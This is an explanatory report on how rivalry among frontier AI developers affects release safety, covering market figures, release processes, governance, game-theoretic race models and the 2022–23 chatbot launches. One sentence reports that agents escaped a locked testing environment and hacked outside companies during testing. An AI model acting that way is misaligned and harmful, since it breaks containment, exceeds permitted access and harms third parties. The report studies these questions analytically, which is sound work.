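# Competition and Self-Regulation Among AI Developers: Whether They Make Model Releases Safer

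## What AI developers compete for and how a release is decided

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, which means making it available outside the company, to the public or to chosen users. A new model does not need a general licence, as a medicine or an airliner does. The developer chooses most of the tests, judges the results and picks the date, while its rivals are weeks or months ahead or behind. Race dynamics are the effects that fear of a rival getting ahead has on each developer's choices. The main check on this pressure is self-regulation, meaning rules without legal force that companies set for themselves, singly or together.

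Developers formed their release habits while working with pre-general models, which are not yet able to match people across nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether the newest models are still pre-general.

### The developers and their market

In September 2026, Connor Martin counted four leading companies in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Meta, which owns Facebook, is not far behind, and neither are several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

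No developer keeps the lead for long. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. Epoch AI's scores for the first half of 2026 give an idea of how close together the top models are.

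| Release date (2026) | Model | Developer | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 | 152.3–163.1 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 153.8–164.1 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 155.4–165.5 |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
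| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.3 | 153.5–163.9 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 158.3 | 154.6–165.9 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |

Less than seven points separate the lowest score from the highest, and the uncertainty around any single score is wider than that. Many changes of leader are therefore too close to be certain, but they still produce headlines and sales.

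Developers behind the frontier are also close enough to matter. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose release nobody can undo, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. If that gap holds, a developer that withholds a model can expect one of similar general ability to be freely available within half a year. Epoch AI's index does not measure danger, so the gap in any particular hazardous skill could be longer or shorter.

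Revenue depends heavily on having a recent model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A developer that delays a release by two or three months could therefore lose a large part of the model's best earning period, although some customers would presumably keep paying for the older one in the meantime.

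For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI took in about $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. OpenAI's figure also comes from an unnamed source, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Earlier in the autumn, the same accounting difference led investors to credit OpenAI with an annualised run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $70 billion, when September's actual figure was nearer $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate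 gap*. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

OpenAI and Anthropic started with different customers. According to *Race to a Trillion*, published in the newsletter AI Central in April 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, most of whom paid nothing, while Anthropic drew roughly 80% of its revenue from businesses. Since then, the two have come to compete for the same buyers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, now says most of its revenue comes from business customers, and by the end of September Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, up from around 1,500 in 2025. The companies also compete on price. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. When prices fall this fast, a visibly better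 model is one of the few things that lets a developer charge more than its rivals, which is another reason to rush its release.

Competition for capital has the same effect. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to at least $417 billion in payments for chips and servers, which it owes regardless of its sales. To help pay for this, it became the first frontier AI company to go public, listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing and a private placement together raised over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety concerns as the reason, so investor pressure is evidently not the only consideration. Amazon and Google, which both sell competing models, also own nearly 15% and around 13% of Anthropic, respectively.

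Developers also compete for staff and for standing with customers and governments, which are harder to value in money. Anthropic employs only about 5,300 people, so losing a few from an important team could hurt it, and staff have opinions about safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework able to slow AI development. They cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow alone. A developer's standing depends partly on how its rivals behave. In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned its investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation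 on the whole industry. A careful company therefore has a reason to care about its rivals' safeguards as well as its own.

### From training to release

Work on a new model begins with pre-training, in which engineers train the model to predict the next piece of text or other data, adjusting its parameters at each step to improve its predictions. This requires an enormous amount of data and takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but doesn't work well as an assistant.

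Further training turns the model into a product. People provide examples of good answers and rate the model's attempts, while automated graders reward it for solving math or programming problems. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Training and testing usually overlap, so testers may examine an earlier version than the one the public gets.

The developer's own staff then test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or working for long periods without supervision, and for bad behaviour, including deception and attempts to get round restrictions. Part of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the model into doing what it should not. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. If the results reach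 a capability threshold in that policy, the company must add safeguards before release, such as filters that scan requests and answers, or tighter security around the model's parameters.

External evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, normally test a model late in the process. They get temporary access and report what they find. The developer generally decides what they may see and for how long. Testing is also the easiest stage to shorten, because a company cannot shorten a training run much once it has started, but it can give testers one week when they asked for three.

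Executives then decide whether to sign off on the release, weighing the test results, the safeguards and the commercial schedule. The evidence seldom settles the decision. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to spot capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them and build safeguards in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

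The developer usually publishes a safety report, called a system card or model card, with the model. It describes the tests and safeguards. Because the report tends to appear on launch day, outsiders can criticise the decision to release the model but rarely influence it. In a general release, everyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface. In a staged release, a few chosen users get it first, which gives the developer time to watch for misuse before widening access. A company that hosts its own model can still restrict or withdraw it after release, but permanently loses that option if it publishes the weights.

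Even a careful release decision cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier, during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

### Who can say no

Evaluators and safety staff can object to a release, and staff can resign or go public, but it is usually the chief executive and a few senior officers who can veto it. The board has authority over them. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

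Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on other matters that go to shareholders. According to a Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), ordinary investors have "zero voice in how the company is run".

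This shields management from shareholders who might want faster releases, but it protects much less against a management that wants them itself. The trust chooses directors but does not approve models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He regards it as a sound governance body but not a safety body.

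### Forms of self-regulation

The simplest form of self-regulation is a company's own policy, such as a safety framework or a pledge by its chief executive. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company can rewrite such a policy without anyone else's consent.

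When developers jointly promise restraint, each has less reason to fear losing the market to a rival, provided it can tell whether the others are keeping their word. Competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Many promises of restraint are conditional pledges, which bind a company only if its rivals meet the same standard or if it is far enough ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company would admit embedded evaluators (outsiders with continuing, employee-like access) on its own, but would slow frontier development only if the industry did so together. Amodei's promise three weeks later had no such condition. The two positions are compatible if he meant holding back a particular model until it is safe, but hard to reconcile if he meant a slower pace overall.

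Developers also make voluntary commitments to governments, as several did at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A government can publicise a breach or threaten legislation, but it cannot enforce these commitments as it would a statute.

The line between self-regulation and government regulation is debatable, because a rule can have legal force and still leave the important judgements to the companies. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times has called the system of government rules that the big AI companies propose "tantamount to self-regulation".

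### Two hypotheses about rivalry

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, examined the ordinary incentives for product safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) and asked how racing between developers would affect those incentives.

The racing hypothesis is that competition leads developers to weaken their safeguards. Suppose that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that time or money spent on safety adds less to speed than if it were spent on other work. A company can then improve its expected position by testing less. Its rivals fall behind, so they test less too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would prefer that they all be careful, but none can bring that about alone.

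The argument holds only if moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues listed what a leader might gain: data, hardware, talent and customers who find it hard to switch. They granted that latecomers have advantages too, such as learning from the leader's research, and that these sometimes outweigh the leader's. The current market gives mixed evidence. A seven-week lead is not a permanent advantage, but a company that earns most of its revenue from models under six months old has to keep releasing new ones, and the same paper allowed for a perpetual race of this kind. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

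According to the trust hypothesis, competition leads AI developers to strengthen their safeguards. Customers who want safe products will avoid unsafe ones or pay less for them, and a company that releases something harmful damages its reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. Employees care about the effects of their work, so a developer with a poor record may struggle to recruit. If this is right, competition for business customers and scarce researchers should raise safety standards without any agreement among developers.

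Buyers can reward safety only if they can see it, and Askell and colleagues doubted that most buyers of complex AI systems could. Third parties harmed by a system also cannot take their business elsewhere, because they were never customers. Drug makers want to reach the market quickly too, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces together had made failures expensive. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer and has overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue, but this does not settle whether buyers reward safety, because it won its business customers largely with programming tools, which they might have bought from any developer.

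Both hypotheses could be true, but of different harms. A chatbot that insults a customer makes the news within hours, and the customer can leave. A model that gives slight help to someone planning an attack may leave no evidence that a buyer could act on. If racing has the stronger effect, testing periods should get shorter when a rival's launch is near, and promises should weaken once competitors catch up. If trust matters more, a safety failure should drive away a developer's customers and staff, and rivals should copy stronger safeguards because they attract buyers.

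## What models and experiments predict about racing and safety

Game theorists have built mathematical models of the racing hypothesis in which each developer chooses the level of care that serves it best, given what its rivals are likely to do. The models leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they show which conditions matter, such as the size of the lead, the number of rivals and how much a company minds losing. Some of their predictions conflict, and real release decisions can help show which models fit better.

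### How a narrow lead erodes safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

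A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader when

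s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader responds by cutting its own safety, since it can beat the runner-up while staying safer by almost Δ. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches Δ/e, because the runner-up then gains nothing by going lower. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can maintain complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

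With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.1, but that would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.2). If the leader had chosen 0.5, the runner-up would have undercut it, because winning would have been worth 0.4 and losing only 0.25. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety level to 0.4.

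Both teams would do far better if they could agree to be completely safe. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. But the runner-up would then be tempted to lower its safety level to just under 0.9 and take the prize, so the agreement would need to be enforced.

For companies, enmity is mostly about money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that a firm may well prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because coming first is not worth that much or because a disaster would damage the economy it depends on. That suggests an e below 1. Leads of about seven weeks suggest that Δ is also small, but nobody knows how to convert scores on a capability index into the model's units. The model predicts that a shrinking lead should reduce safety, but it can't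 be used to estimate by how much.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners adds little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e and µ are both 0.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
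|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. When everyone's capability is public, adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead, from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team in a larger field therefore bears the consequences of its own carelessness less often, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same, so the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en).

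Extra teams reduce the danger, however, if skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and e still at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

The race is always safest when teams lack information, because a team that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to take a specific gamble. Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as more knowledge bringing more danger, but their results do not always fit that summary. With the values in the table, full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, although private knowledge is usually safer when enmity is at its maximum.

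AI developers today are close to the public case, since they can test each other's released models and read the same leaderboards. This does not mean that openness about safety is harmful, because the information in the game-theoretic model concerns capability, and its teams cannot prove to each other that they are taking precautions. The model does not cover a developer that could verify a rival's safeguards.

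### How unsafe development spreads

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams calculate their best move. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies have been succeeding. In *To regulate or not*, they simulated 100 developers racing in pairs. A careful developer spends a little on precautions and moves at normal speed. A careless one skips the precautions and moves v times as fast, but has probability p of losing everything it has gained. Some developers start careful and then copy whatever their opponent did last.

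When the final prize, B, is much larger than anything a developer earns along the way, the outcome depends almost entirely on v and p. Two careful developers split the prize and get B/2 each. Two careless developers also split it, but they finish v times sooner, so over the same period each can expect (1 − p)vB/2. Care is better for the pair when

p > 1 − 1/v.

This doesn't mean that care will spread. A careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)vB, and the careful one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, care pays better on average only when B/2 is larger than (1 − p)vB + (1 − p)vB/2, which simplifies to

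p > 1 − 1/(3v).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, carelessness is risky enough that developers avoid it without being told to. Below 0.33, the developers as a group gain from taking the risk. Between the two, careless development takes over even though all developers would be better off if they were all careful. At p = 0.5, for example, two careful developers get 0.5B each and two careless ones get 0.375B each, but a careless developer facing a careful one gets 0.75B.

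Han and colleagues call this middle region the dilemma zone and argue that this is where regulation helps. The zone grows as more teams join, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, who then wins. Their measure of what is best counts only the developers' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public, so the claim that risk-taking is beneficial below 0.33 applies only to developers.

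The length of the race also matters. If the final prize is very distant, developers care more about what they earn in each round, and careful strategies spread. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma can then reverse, so that developers are more careful than is good for their joint profits. In these long races, the chance of getting caught matters more than speed, because a developer caught being careless loses that round's earnings. It is debatable which kind of race AI companies are in. They release models frequently and depend heavily on current revenue, which suggests a long race, but there is also talk of an enormous prize for whoever first builds human-level AI, as in a short race.

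### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won a £2 bonus.

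Winners who had made unsafe choices could later lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, and half that for a winner who had done so half the time.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups (an effect size of −0.03 standard deviations). They also expected an earlier gambling task to predict who would take risks in the race, but it did not.

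The researchers added the 10% group later, and it made unsafe choices more often than the other two groups, 64% of the time. The difference was small to moderate, at about a third of a standard deviation. It is hard to interpret because the groups played at different times and had different members. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, for example, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels in later rounds were no longer statistically significant.

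In the researchers' exploratory analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, when the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. In the most detailed model, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen safe development, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After making an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the idea that companies match a rival's carelessness than to the idea that companies take more risks when they fall behind.

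The experiment also left out harm to others, which is what worries people most about AI. A player's unsafe choices could wipe out only that player's own earnings. People playing for a few pounds may also behave quite differently from executives with investors, lawyers and months to decide.

A follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models on the same game, with 60 runs of each. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored both studies, so the two are not independent. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%, and people were at 56%. Each model's play also varied much less than people's. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. All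 11 appeared among the human players, while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

Telling a model that its executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tried races with three to five players, but adding players had no consistent effect in the two models tested. They warn that a language model can make a valid move without understanding the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models to simulate AI companies, and they add little to what we know about the companies.

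The human results also fit the theory poorly. According to Pham and colleagues, the evolutionary model at its main settings predicts 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe play at the three risk levels. People chose unsafe development 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the human results more closely by adding a lot of random behaviour to the model, which is reasonable for human players but makes the fit less impressive.

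### Why companies might race at a loss

In the models above, a race is worth winning. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked whether companies would keep racing even if winning were not worthwhile. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with less safety work.

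In the model, each company can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative even for the companies, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to build it, and why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up.

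*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling when companies choose to deploy. The risk of catastrophe appears in every company's payoff, so it cancels out when a company compares deploying now with letting a rival go first. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow the race. The argument is weaker if one company's AI would be much safer than another's. A careful company in the lead could then reduce the danger by winning, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to let it win.

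Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that restraint by a single company can help. If one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible when the company can rewrite its own policy. They also found that giving companies more resources always speeds up AGI, but makes it safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few companies. Nobody knows whether the current number of leading developers is above or below the number at which the effect reverses.

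Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about a developer acting alone. Gan modelled the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each may use for research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one developer follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

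These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between the two causes of racing is more useful. Developers race because they compete for the commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition accounts for an average of 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, its share falls to 44%.

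Gan's and Armstrong's models also make opposite predictions about closely matched developers. In Armstrong's model, there is no safety at all when neither team has a lead, because either can win by cutting corners. In Gan's model, developers that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the coordinated pace, because none of them can get ahead by going faster. Real developers keep much of their research private, so they can still gain an advantage by speeding up, and being closely matched is more likely to have the effect that Armstrong predicts.

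### What makes cooperation possible

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts the others to cooperate, it gains a lot if everyone does, it loses little if it is the only careful one, it gains little by exploiting the care of others, and it loses a lot if nobody is careful.

The conditions fit into one inequality. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability q. Let R be its payoff when both are careful, S when it alone is careful, T when it alone is careless, and P when both are careless. Care is the better choice when

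qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

In an illustrative case, a company's payoff is 4 if it and its rival are both careful (R), 0 if only it is careful (S), 5 if only its rival is careful (T) and 1 if neither is (P). Carelessness is then always the better choice, even for a company that completely trusts its rival to be careful. If liability or lost customers reduced T to 3, care would be better whenever the probability that the rival is careful (q) was above one half. Anything that increases trust, such as letting outsiders inspect safeguards, can then lead a company to choose care. An agreement that leaves T unchanged relies on companies acting against their own interests.

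Askell and colleagues suggested several ways to improve these numbers: correcting exaggerated beliefs about how hostile rivals are, collaborating on safety research, opening development to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Some of these also reduce what Armstrong calls enmity. For instance, joint research can help a company benefit from a rival's success.

### Where real companies differ from the models

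Most of these models describe a single race with one prize. But AI companies release new systems every few months, so a company that cuts corners on safety in one release may face retaliation or mistrust at the next. This can discourage companies from cutting corners, provided that they can detect when a rival does so and still care about future releases. A company that expects to win the whole prize with its next system has little reason to worry about its reputation afterwards.

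Liability makes carelessness more expensive for the developer. In Han and colleagues' game, it would act like an increase in p, and a large enough increase would move developers out of the dilemma zone. Liability works best for harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for, and a catastrophe might meet neither condition. Reputation is also limited, because it deters only failures that customers can see.

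The models also treat safety work purely as a competitive disadvantage, although some of it improves the product, since businesses want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. The models are more relevant to precautions that customers never see, such as an extra month of testing whether an AI system could help someone make biological weapons.

None of these models allows for disagreement among a company's staff, executives and board, so they can mispredict how a company responds to pressure even when they describe the pressure correctly.

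The cases can test the predictions below, although they often have other explanations. For example, a shorter testing period may result from better automated tests, and a delay that a company attributes to safety may be due to a shortage of chips.

| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shorten testing when a rival is close and lengthen it when they are well ahead | Armstrong and colleagues | Testing takes the same time whatever rivals do |
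| A developer relaxes a safeguard soon after a rival does | Fernández Domingos and Han | Developers keep safeguards that rivals have dropped |
| Developers that are behind take more risks than leaders | Fernández Domingos and Han, on weak evidence | Leaders have the weaker safeguards |
| Developers take less care as more companies reach the frontier | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Han and colleagues | Standards hold or rise as new companies arrive |
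| Rivals slow down when one company credibly does so | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan expects only a partial response | Rivals carry on at the same speed or accelerate |
| Companies that consider AI dangerous keep building it and ask for rules that bind everyone | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A leading company drops out of the race on its own |
| Promises last longer when outsiders can see a breach | Askell and colleagues; Han and colleagues on long races | Companies break visible and hidden promises equally often |

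## ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard: rival releases in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all released chatbots between the end of November 2022 and late March 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT came first and changed its rivals' plans. Since 2019, OpenAI had been developing an argument that releasing early was responsible.

### The argument for releasing early models

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It held back the full version because people might use it to produce spam, fake news or abuse in bulk. Anyone could download a small version with 124 million parameters, and OpenAI published larger ones in May and August while sharing the biggest with selected research partners. In November it published the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The lack of evidence could mean that the caution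 had worked or that the danger had been small. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing, which showed that a staged release limits access only until somebody else can build the same thing.

OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, through its own servers, where the company could monitor use and cut off users. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that the abuse it had found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which differed from the political disinformation it had worried about. This difference became a main argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models and using experience with each to prepare for the next.

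Altman argued more fully for gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). In his view, laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model, so some failures will appear only after release. It is better to discover them while models are too weak to do much damage. He also argued that governments and the public need time to adapt, which they would not get if a company developed a very powerful system in private and then released it all at once.

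The argument holds only if lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones, the developer acts on them, and early releases don't speed up rivals so much that the time gained for learning disappears. Altman gave a partial answer to the last concern. He argued that if powerful AI arrives sooner, there will be fewer spare chips for a sudden jump in capability, so progress should be more gradual.

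In 2019, Askell and colleagues at OpenAI had described a stricter standard than iterative deployment. They wrote that responsible development included being willing to delay a system until its developer had established that it posed no risk to consumers or the public. Developers who deploy iteratively accept that some of the evidence will come only after release.

### From the first Claude to Bard

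| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude and does not release it |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 |
| November 2022 | Users in India complain about a Bing chatbot that Microsoft is testing |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and opens it to selected testers |
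| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches Bing Chat as a limited preview |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft restricts the length of Bing conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic opens access to Claude |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, could have released a chatbot first. After visiting the company, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (2023) that it had held Claude back because employees feared misuse. Anthropic gave a slightly different reason in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It had not wanted to speed up AI progress by demonstrating what the model could do, and had used it for safety research instead. It began to release Claude once the gap between it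 and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's work on Claude may have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. According to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic (2023), OpenAI heard rumours in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its leaders decided to release one first. They used GPT-3.5, which was already available to customers through OpenAI's programming interface, and called the result a research preview. Most of the staff expected modest interest. Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users.

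Google had shown its own experimental chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to general use. When employees asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed an opportunity, its leaders said Google had more to lose than a small company if its chatbot gave wrong answers. That month The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and were moving teams onto AI products. Google then created a "green lane" to get products through internal reviews faster.

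Microsoft was both OpenAI's largest investor and its competitor. It had begun building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, before ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI gave it only a few weeks' notice of the launch. Some Microsoft employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, while others thought that Bing could learn from how the public used it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Lokmat Times (2023). OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly on putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, because it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers, but Microsoft went ahead. On the day the new Bing launched, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

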